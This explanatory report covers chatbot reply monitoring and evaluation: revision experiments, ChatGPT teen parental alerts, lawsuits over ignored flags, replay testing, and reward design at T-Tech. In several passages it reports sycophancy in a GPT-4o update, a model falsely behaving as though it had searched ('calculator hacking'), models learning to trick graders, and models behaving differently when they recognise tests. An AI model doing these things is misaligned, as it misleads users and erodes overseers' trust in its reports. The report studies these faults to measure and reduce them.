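The full diagnosis nearly doubled Claude's success rate and lowered its rate of incorrect actions from 56% to 46%. A general description helped less, probably because a chatbot told only that some detail is wrong still has to find out which one. But nearly three quarters of Claude's conversations failed even with the full diagnosis.

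Llama's results vary too much between runs to show an improvement. Each figure is the average of two runs and equals its standard deviation, which implies that one run in each condition had no successes. Claude's two runs were close together, so its gain is more convincing.

The test was also simpler than a live conversation because the researchers gave the chatbot the correct history at every turn instead of its own earlier replies. The chatbot never had to recover from a previous mistake, and no user reacted to its revisions. ToolCritic had been trained on the tools used in the test, so an operator with different tools would need new training examples and another test. Every turn would also take longer, since the monitor has to read each draft and the chatbot has to write a second one after a flag.

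### Revisions that spoil correct replies

The researchers inspected 100 of Claude's conversations to see what the revisions did to individual replies. They report that with full feedback, 26.67% of the revisions corrected a wrong reply and another 26.67% improved a reply that was already correct. With only a general description of the error, 55.56% of the revisions made no useful difference.

The paper doesn't give the counts, but all its percentages fit totals of 45 for each version of ToolCritic and 37 for self-correction. Totals twice as large would also fit, but only if every count happened to be even. The table shows the counts calculated from the smaller totals.

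| Outcome | Full diagnosis | General description | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful difference | 13 | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong reply made correct | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct reply made better | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct reply made wrong | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Error missed | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Error found but not corrected | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 37 |

So the 26.67% is 12 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 41%. The full diagnosis produced 24 helpful revisions and the general description 7, a gap too large to be chance. The gap between 12 and 5 corrected errors is less certain. It is also unclear how the researchers arrived at so few cases, since ToolCritic detected errors in 23% of Claude's turns. At that rate, 100 conversations as long as the paper's nine-turn example would contain about 200 turns with detected errors.

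These counts suggest that ToolCritic was less precise on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. With the full diagnosis, it prompted 40 revisions, not counting the five errors it missed. Only 12 of those 40 drafts seem to have been wrong, a precision of 30%, compared with about 80% in the earlier test. Counting another 12 drafts that improved when revised raises the precision to 60%, which may be fairer, since some of them had minor faults.

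Most false flags did no harm, because the chatbot's second draft was at least as good as its first. But about 28 of the 40 drafts were correct before revision, and the chatbot introduced errors into 3 of them, or 11%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 4% to 27%. The software didn't check the revised replies, so in real use these errors would have reached the user.

Self-correction also made some correct replies wrong. It lowered Mistral's success rate from 7.4% to 6.3%, so it must have broken more conversations than it fixed. Earlier research that Hamad and colleagues cite found that language models are poor at locating their own errors but better at correcting them once someone points them out. All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may handle feedback better.

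Better chatbots may also benefit less from automatic revision, because they make fewer errors for the monitor to find. Suppose revision fixes three quarters of the bad drafts that a monitor flags and spoils a tenth of the good drafts it flags. With 50 bad drafts in 1,000, the monitor from the first example flags 40 bad and 50 good ones. Revision fixes 30 and spoils 5, so the number of bad replies falls from 50 to 25. With 10 bad drafts in 1,000, the same monitor flags 8 bad and about 52 good ones, and revision fixes 6 and spoils 5. With only 5 bad drafts, revision fixes 3 and spoils 5, so customers would be better off without revision.

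In general, revision reduces the number of bad replies only if the monitor's precision exceeds

spoiled share / (spoiled share + fixed share)

which here is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.75), or about 12%. An operator can estimate both shares by having people compare drafts with their revisions, without telling them which is which.

Automatic revision can also cost more than staff checks. At the 0.7 threshold, staff checks brought the shop's total to 960 euros. Automatic revision would leave 25 bad replies, which would cost 1,500 euros at 60 euros each, even if the software were free. A better arrangement is to run the monitor again on each revision and send staff only those it flags a second time. If the monitor is as accurate on revisions as on first drafts, staff would check about 16 drafts instead of 90, 13 bad replies would get through, and the total would fall to about 844 euros. However, three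 more customers would receive a false promise than if staff checked every flagged draft. The saving would shrink if the monitor kept flagging the same good replies, which it may well do.

### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

An alert helps only if it reaches someone in time to act. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025 and made them part of ChatGPT for Teens, its protections for users aged 13 to 17, launched on 18 August 2026. If a parent and teenager have linked accounts, OpenAI can notify the parent about conversations that suggest a risk of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since September 2026, an eating disorder.

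Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a test by its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute published the report on 6 October, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the product launched and half after, and rated it an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then wrote as one of four invented teenagers in crisis, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but no alert was sent for any of the accounts, then or later.

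Longer tests on other accounts produced four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 541 prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, from a second account. This again produced two alerts, this time within an hour of testing on the topic.

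None of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation, and none was repeated when the dangerous conversations continued. A parent who reads an alert in the evening can't tell whether the conversation happened ten minutes ago or that morning.

Common Sense Media concludes that parental alerts seem to depend on what an account has discussed over time, not on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert.

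After reviewing a draft of the report, OpenAI offered another explanation. Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, a requirement OpenAI has since added to its help page. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and they stood by their interpretation. OpenAI told the broadcaster WHYY that it doesn't believe the testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT’s teen safeguards work in practice" (*Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*).

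OpenAI's explanation covers some of the accounts that produced no alerts, but not those linked for longer. The report doesn't give the number in each group. If six accounts were eligible for alerts, seeing none would still be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 39%. So the test is good evidence that alerts often fail to arrive after an explicit disclosure, but it can't show that they never arrive.

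The evidence that an account's history matters is weaker. The two accounts that produced alerts had been used to discuss crises for weeks, but they had also been linked for longer and used to send many more serious prompts, each of which could have triggered an alert. To separate these explanations, testers could link new accounts, use half of them for homework and half for repeated talk of distress, and send the same explicit disclosure from all of them a week later. Whatever the cause, parents who didn't know about the three-hour delay would have had no reason to doubt that the alerts were already working.

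The institute also tested whether ChatGPT itself directed teenagers to help. Three psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource in 77% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 74% after it. That difference is about six prompts and could be due to chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell more clearly, from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The model may also have changed between July and September, so the new teen settings aren't necessarily responsible for these differences.

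Besides missing referrals, ChatGPT made needless ones. It gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 needed one. Common Sense Media warns that a teenager who keeps seeing needless referrals may stop reading them. The institute's director told Indiana Public Media that ChatGPT should provide resources in every case that warrants them. A chatbot could meet that target by adding a hotline to every reply, so the target should also limit needless referrals.

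A false alert to a parent can do more harm than a needless referral. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said contacting him would put her in danger. An alert sent to him could have harmed her even if the flag was correct. An operator therefore has to decide who should receive an alert as well as when to send it. Someone may need to read the conversation first.

### Flags in Raine v. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

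Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system scored his messages for signs of self-harm and flagged them repeatedly, but that the company did nothing in response. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations when its monitor detected suicidal thoughts or plans.

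OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as saying he was inventing a character. It also argued that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

If the Raines are right, the monitor detected the danger and the failure came afterwards. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is consistent with that, because a referral in the chat doesn't bring in another person. An operator that groups flags by account, as Anthropic does, can respond differently as flags accumulate, for example by having a person read the conversation after the third flag in a week.

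The claim about the flags is still an allegation, because the case had not ended by the latest reports. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the case be coordinated with similar lawsuits, 13 in total according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and adds that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge was appointed. Families were still pursuing claims against OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

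In another dispute, OpenAI acted on a flag by closing the user's account, but the plaintiffs argue that it should have done more. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to one lawsuit, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the shooting.

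The plaintiffs allege that the investigators who read the conversations saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI disputes this. Its chief strategy officer told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role in such decisions.

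A false report to the police can also do serious harm, for instance if officers arrive at the home of someone who was writing a crime story. That is a reason to have trained people read the conversation before anyone calls the police. But after OpenAI closed her ChatGPT account, the user opened a second one and continued her conversations. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

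## Measuring whether replies improved

After acting on its monitor's flags, an operator still has to find out whether replies improved. Suppose the shop corrects the help page about the two-year guarantee, and the monitor flags 7% of conversations the next month, down from 9%. The correction may have caused the drop, but customers may also have asked easier questions that month, or the provider may have updated the model behind the chatbot.

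### Four ways to compare two versions

| Design | What it can prove | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The new version does better on these questions | Customers ask other questions |
| Replay | The new version writes a better next reply to real messages | Outdated records, and no reaction from the customer |
| Before-and-after comparison | Live replies changed | Anything else that changed at the same time |
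| A/B test | The new version caused the difference | A measure that misses the fault |

A fixed test set is a set of questions with known answers, used to compare the old and new versions of a chatbot. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that uses one to screen fixes. When a fault becomes too common, the system generates several fixes, such as a new instruction or an extra check, and runs each on the test set. A fix goes on to a live test only if it beats the current version by a statistically significant margin, for example at the 5% level. Anyone can repeat the test, because the questions and the scoring stay the same. But a system that tries many fixes can pass useless ones by luck. If ten useless fixes each have a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does.

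To replay a stored conversation, the operator cuts it off after a customer's message and has the new version write the next reply. Replayed conversations look less like tests than ordinary test sets do, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 guess which conversations were tests. It labelled about 5% of both live and replayed conversations as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of those from ordinary test sets. The weakness of replay is that the customer can't respond to the new reply, so if the new version asks for an order number, the operator can't tell what would have happened next.

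A before-and-after comparison captures customers' reactions, but also the effects of seasonal changes, new products and every other repair made in the meantime. Those effects can be large. In Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT data, the typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Restoring the old help page and then bringing back the new one gives stronger evidence. If the fault returns and then disappears again, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

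An A/B test avoids drift because both versions serve the same mix of customers in the same weeks. The operator should randomly assign customers rather than conversations, so that one version doesn't contradict what the other promised the same customer.

### The comparison that would isolate monitoring

To show that monitoring helped, an A/B test has to use the same chatbot in both groups, with the monitor on for one and off for the other. People who don't know which group a conversation came from then grade the replies customers saw. They also have to count unanswered questions, or a monitor that withheld every reply to a difficult question would score very well.

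*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) shows how to grade replies. Experts chose between replies from different versions of a chatbot without knowing which version had written them, and their verdicts took precedence over automated scores. Each of the three rounds used 15 items per version. That can reveal a strong preference, but a fault that occurs in 5% of replies has a 46% chance of being absent from a sample of 15. If the monitor sends standard texts, graders may learn to recognise them, which makes it harder to hide the version. A rubric with specific criteria leaves less room for graders' expectations to affect the grades.

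After-the-fact monitoring needs a different test, because a repair normally reaches every customer. The operator would have to run two copies of the chatbot for several months. One team would repair the first copy using the monitor's flags, and another would spend the same number of hours repairing the second using complaints and randomly chosen conversations. Without the second team, the test would compare repairs with no repairs, and the measured benefit would include improvements that people could have made without the monitor.

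Few operators could justify removing a critical monitor, such as one for suicide risk, for half their users. For ethical reasons, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested a chatbot with an AI supervisor only on simulated scenarios. Operators can still compare a new monitor with their existing one.

Six searches of preprints and medical papers found no study that met all the conditions for isolating the effect of monitoring. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. T-Tech's live A/B test can't isolate the effect either, because it compared the company's new chatbot with an older one of a different kind.

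Several studies meet some of the conditions. The ToolCritic experiment compared the same chatbots with and without a monitor, but on prepared conversations with no live users. Stoianov and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as a support chatbot with and without a step in which it checked its draft against the evidence and the rules. The check lowered the share of answers flagged for hallucinations from 17.5% to 15.8% (the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points). But it also lowered the share of cases in which the chatbot addressed the customer's need, from 86.0% to 82.9%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it may have missed the same errors in both roles.

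*SWE-Clar* (2026) counts how many replies a review step corrected and how many it made wrong. A reviewer called the Supervisor checked replies to questions from AI coding agents before the agents received them. It sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. Of those, 46.0% went from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 242 correct replies, or 5.5 percentage points across all the questions. The recipients were programs, though, and a human customer might not wait for a revised reply.

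In *VeriSim* (2026), a verifier checked the statements of simulated patients, which researchers use to test medical AI, and cut their hallucination rate from about 24% to 6.7%. An LLM judge graded all 2,100 conversations, and people checked 300 of its grades. This grading was better than in most such comparisons, but no real user depended on the replies. *EduGuard* (2026) reports that removing the verifier from a programming tutor nearly doubled the tutor's hallucinations. A stricter verifier reduced them further but rejected too many acceptable replies.

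*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a randomised trial in which people used a mental health chatbot and staff read every piece of text it generated. The staff marked whether the text gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. No group used the same chatbot without its safeguards, so the trial could show how often the safeguards failed but not how many bad replies they prevented.

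These results make it plausible that a monitor reduces the errors it checks for, but they are weaker evidence about whether users end up better off. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies in mental healthcare, cites evidence from Collins and colleagues that safeguards made outcomes worse. This secondhand summary deserves little weight on its own, but it is a reason to test for harm as well as benefit.

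### Replay in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested how well replay predicts a new model's faults. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) summarises the method, and Williams and colleagues give the details. To predict GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying information, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An LLM judge checked these replies for 20 types of fault, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. After the release, the same judge graded live conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compared the two fault rates.

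They did the same retrospectively for earlier models. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 from after GPT-5.4's release, which they used to check the predictions.

The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means predicting 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

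An operator choosing between two versions may care more about whether a fault will become more or less common. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a fault's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine types of forbidden content across three releases.

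| Cases counted | Replay correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| All cases except extremism | 17 of 24 (71%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

OpenAI emphasises the result in the first row, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The second row is closer to what an operator could expect in advance. The third row, calculated from the paper's list of results, leaves out extremist content. The difficult prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they gave no prediction and counted as wrong all three times. Failing to give a prediction is a weakness, but most of replay's overall advantage comes from extremist content alone.

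The researchers had also registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The results didn't support it. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 faults, but not on average. It was more useful for faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better on 8 of those 11.

Most of the largest errors came from unrealistic replay rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers learned this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. If replay were perfectly realistic, the replayed and live rates would differ only by chance. Without this source of error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator can run the same check by having its current chatbot replay its own conversations before testing a new one.

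Conversations are difficult to replay realistically when the chatbot uses tools. An order that was in transit when the customer wrote may have arrived by the time of the replay, and if the chatbot cancelled an order in the original conversation, the replay must not cancel it again. In a separate test with coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only data, a judge could barely tell replayed work from real work. A shop could store a copy of each order record as it was during the original conversation and return that copy during replay.

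OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A smaller operator can only measure faults that are more common than that. If it replays 10,000 messages and finds no case of a fault, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower fault rate. That is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model.

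The results validate the replay but not the judge, because the same judge produced both the predicted and the live rates. If it misses half of all false claims, both rates will be half the true one and the prediction will still look accurate. When a fault is rare, most of the cases the judge flags may also be false alarms, in both the replay and live use. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier safety reports, and the researchers acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect. An operator that copies the method still has to test its own judge against human labels.

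### Sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-5

An A/B test can also miss a serious fault that nobody measures. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results had generally looked good on fixed sets of prompts and in a small A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between replies, and patterns of use.

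Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

The A/B test measured user approval, which flattery tends to increase. Users may have liked the new version, but random assignment makes a comparison fair only on what the test measures. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the replies had improved.

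OpenAI initially said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic. One of them added users' clicks to the scores that guided training, which weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. An operator that tests three repairs separately should therefore also test them together. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may help, although some people could enjoy flattery for months. After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over testers' concerns even when A/B results looked good.

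To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy on conversations like those in real use and used the score as a reward signal, the number that training optimizes. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. OpenAI also measured random samples of live replies in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

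The improvement was at least as large with real users, which is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned to do well on the test messages. However, OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary, and the GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy gives only the relative fall. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The section also doesn't identify who or what graded the live sample. If OpenAI used the grader from training, the live figures miss any sycophancy that grader can't detect.

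### Training on the score that judges success

Training a chatbot to lower a judge's flattery score can make the score less trustworthy. The score falls if the chatbot flatters users less, but also if it flatters them in ways the judge doesn't recognise, and training rewards both.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are sycophantic, and the judge catches 80 of them. After training, only 50 of 1,000 are sycophantic, but most of the obvious cases are gone, so the judge catches just 20. The judge's count has fallen by 75%, while the true number has fallen by 50%. A test with live users wouldn't reveal the difference if the same judge graded it. OpenAI's GPT-5 card describes this risk in its discussion of deception, warning that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because doing so earns a high reward.

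The same thing can happen without training. An engineer who rewords the chatbot's instructions until the judge's score improves will also keep some changes that raise the score without improving the replies. The repair system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* scores possible fixes with the same nine measures used to monitor live conversations. If one of those measures has a blind spot, the system could choose a fix that exploits it and report that the problem is solved.

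T-Tech's chatbot was trained on part of what its hallucination test measured. The judge that Stoianov and colleagues used to measure hallucinations also counted breaches of the company's rules for replies, such as telling a new customer about the bonus for the person who had invited them. When the researchers added a training penalty for breaking the rules, the measured hallucination rate fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. Some of that fall is probably a real improvement, since following the rules was one of the goals, but the lower rate doesn't show that the chatbot invented fewer facts.

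Another version was trained to write replies that resemble the company's answer templates. A judge that compared replies with those templates preferred this version in 74% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. With live customers, however, this version closed fewer conversations without staff help than the version the judge had rated lower.

An operator can guard against this by keeping one measure out of training and tuning. The best measure is human labels on a fresh sample that nobody used to choose the new version. A second LLM judge is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the first.

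### How many conversations a comparison needs

Small improvements take many conversations to detect. Most researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. The number of conversations needed for each version is then

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of bad conversations in the two versions. The 7.85 comes from the two accepted chances of error: it is (1.96 + 0.84)². For a fall from 5% to 4%, the formula gives

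7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

People would have to label about 13,400 conversations for both versions together. At five minutes each, that would take more than 1,100 hours.

A monitor can grade far more conversations, but it also needs more to detect the same improvement. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag 8.75% of the old version's conversations and 8% of the new version's. The difference between versions shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.75, and the false alarms add random variation, so the formula gives about 21,400 conversations per version.

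| Fall in bad conversations | Human-labelled conversations per version | Machine-graded conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 3,200 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 21,400 |
| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 | 373,000 |

The last two rows both describe a fall of one fifth, but measuring the fall in the rarer fault takes about five times as many human labels and 17 times as many machine grades. Because faults become rarer as a chatbot gets better, further improvements become harder to prove.

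The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but several conversations with one customer tend to succeed or fail together. If each customer has three conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, the operator needs about 9,400 human-labelled conversations per version instead of 6,700, an increase of 40%.

Replay needs fewer labels because both versions answer the same messages. Only messages where one version fails and the other succeeds count toward the difference between them. If the new version fixes 2% of replies and spoils 1%, people have to grade about 2,400 pairs of replies to detect the improvement, which is 4,800 replies instead of 13,400. The reduction is smaller if the versions often fail on different messages.

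### Gains and losses that come from the grader

The machine-graded figures are valid only if the monitor has the same error rates on both versions. Otherwise, the comparison can show a false gain or hide a real one. Suppose 5% of conversations are bad in both versions, but the monitor's recall falls from 80% on the old version to 60% on the new one, and its false-positive rate falls from 5% to 4%. It would flag 8.75% of the old version's conversations and 6.8% of the new one's. The shop would see a 22% improvement when replies were no better, and grading more conversations would only make it more confident in that false result.

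An LLM judge can report a change that people don't find. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how language models give advice when their documents contradict each other. They told one model, Mistral-7B, to reconcile the evidence before answering. According to a small LLM judge, the share of dangerous recommendations rose from 18% to 57%, but human labels didn't confirm the rise. The instruction made the model acknowledge contradictions in 97% of cases, up from 12%, and the judge may have counted discussion of a danger as dangerous advice.

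The judge can also correctly detect an improvement but misestimate its size. Yu and colleagues told another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that it could express uncertainty. Dangerous recommendations fell by 48% according to the small judge, 37% according to a larger judge, and 33% according to people. The small judge's agreement with people was close to chance (kappa = 0.12), so the researchers present their findings as qualitative.

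The remedy, as before, is to have people label a random sample from each version and to correct each version's rate separately, so that a difference in the monitor's errors between versions doesn't bias the result. With the monitor above and a very large log, PPI++ would need about 4,600 human labels per version to detect a fall from 5% to 4%, instead of 6,700.

Replacing the judge causes a similar problem in a long series of measurements. Suppose the shop has tracked its flagged rate at 8.75% for a year and then buys a better judge, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If 5% of conversations are still bad, the new judge will flag 6.4%. The shop's chart will show an improvement of more than a quarter in the month it switched judges, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

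Two reasonable-looking graders can differ even more than this. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compares two automated graders of conversations with mental health chatbots. One breaks each conversation into 16 facts and applies four checks, while the other is an LLM judge that decides in a single step. They agreed on only 104 of 294 conversations, or 35%. The judge gave the same verdicts when the researchers ran it three times, so chance didn't cause the disagreement. An operator that switched from one grader to the other could see its measured failure rate change sharply even if its chatbot stayed the same.

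In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time. The report's scores are therefore generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, though they can be compared with the scores for older models in the same table. An operator that changes its judge can keep its own scores comparable over time by storing old replies and having the new judge grade them too. Williams and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5's scores on the difficult prompts, recalculating them because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the originals.

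## A customer-support trial worked through

In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues, who all work for the company T-Tech, published a study of claim checking there, from old staff replies, through training, to live customers. The chatbot answers questions about referral programmes, in which a customer who invites a friend earns a bonus. The old chatbot followed a hand-written decision tree. The new one is a language model that can look up customers' records and search the knowledge base, but can't change anything. It can answer, ask a question, hand the customer to staff or redirect an unrelated request.

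### Staff replies as a source of repairs

Old staff replies are flawed training material because staff can see records that the chatbot can't. If a staff member looks up a payment and writes that the bonus will arrive on Friday, a chatbot trained to imitate that reply learns to give dates it can't check.

T-Tech therefore ran the claim check mentioned earlier, in which a language-model system called Walker verified 74.8% of 8,680 staff claims from 2,760 replies. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. The roughly 2,190 unverified claims pointed to three kinds of repair.

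| What was missing | Claims | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data, such as a reward or a deadline | about 1,130 | Developers extend the chatbot's access to records |
| A general rule in the knowledge base | about 580 | Editors add it |
| Guidance on handling a request | about 480 | Developers change the chatbot's instructions |

For example, Walker found no source for a claim that a customer's status changes within 96 hours, so an editor added the rule to the knowledge base. When no document had the answer, the editor asked the responsible team. Editing took about five days.

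In a test on 100 examples, Walker caught 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of its flags were correct, because the researchers had tuned it to miss as few gaps as possible. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 1,450 of the 2,190 flags were real gaps and Walker missed another 160. The true share of supported claims would then be about 81%. The false alarms do little harm here, because each takes an editor only a few minutes. The missed gaps matter more, because the claims Walker verified later became training targets, and about 2.5% of them would have been unsupported.

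The share of claims and questions that Walker could verify or justify rose from 60.0% in the first run to 75.9% after the revisions. This is weak evidence that the knowledge base improved, because each run used different replies and the researchers changed Walker's instructions along the way. A verified claim can still be false, because the knowledge base can be wrong.

The researchers also tried having a model rewrite the staff replies without the unsupported claims. A chatbot trained on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained to imitate GPT-5.5 doing the staff's job. The rewriting probably often removed the claims the customer had asked about. In the results below, "imitation-trained" therefore refers to the chatbot that imitated GPT-5.5, not staff.

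The food-delivery service Keeta also decided against having its chatbot copy what staff do. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot took only its wording from staff conversations, because staff have different permissions. The researchers trained its first version on conversations handled by an earlier chatbot. That version completed more simulated cases than the untrained model but had more confirmed failures, so imitating another chatbot carried risks too.

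### Turning verified claims into a reward

T-Tech used the verified staff claims as a checklist of what a good reply should contain. During training, the model wrote eight replies to each conversation, and LLM judges scored them. Training then made the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the group's average. The score, or reward, was

reward = min(1, support × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage) + search bonus) × fault factor × length factor

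- Support measures how many of the reply's factual claims agree with the evidence the chatbot retrieved.
- Coverage measures how many of the verified staff claims the reply includes. A reply that misses the customer's need gets a lower value.
- The search bonus is 0.2 × support × the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections that the chatbot opened. Earlier versions had almost stopped searching.
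- The fault factor is 1 − 0.6 × the fault score. The fault score adds a weight of 0.1 to 0.5 for each of ten faults, such as revealing a bonus the customer shouldn't know about, and up to 0.15 for missing the customer's need. It can't exceed 1.
- The length factor is normally 1, and falls if the output is malformed or very long.

Suppose a customer asks why her bonus hasn't arrived. The chatbot's reply makes four claims, three of them supported, so support is 0.75. It includes two of the four verified claims from the staff reply, so coverage is 0.5. The chatbot opened every section it needed, which gives a search bonus of 0.2 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.15. But it didn't tell her what to do next, a fault to which this example gives a weight of 0.2, so the fault factor is 0.88. The reward is

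(0.75 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) + 0.15) × 0.88 × 1 = 0.56

In the study, judges estimated support and coverage by comparing the eight replies, so the values weren't exact counts. The table shows how the reward would change for other replies with the same fault.

| Reply | Support | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Same reply without the unsupported claim | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
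| Complete, but half its claims are unsupported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Fully supported, but misses the question | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No supported claims | 0 | any | 0 |

An invented claim reduces the reward but doesn't eliminate it. A true reply that doesn't answer the question also gets some reward, which keeps the model from inventing facts when it has no useful answer.

The researchers reached this formula by trying simpler ones. When they rewarded only coverage, the judge flagged 76.7% of the resulting chatbot's answers for hallucinations. When they rewarded only support, the judge flagged 24.8%, but the chatbot addressed the customer's need in just 61.8% of cases.

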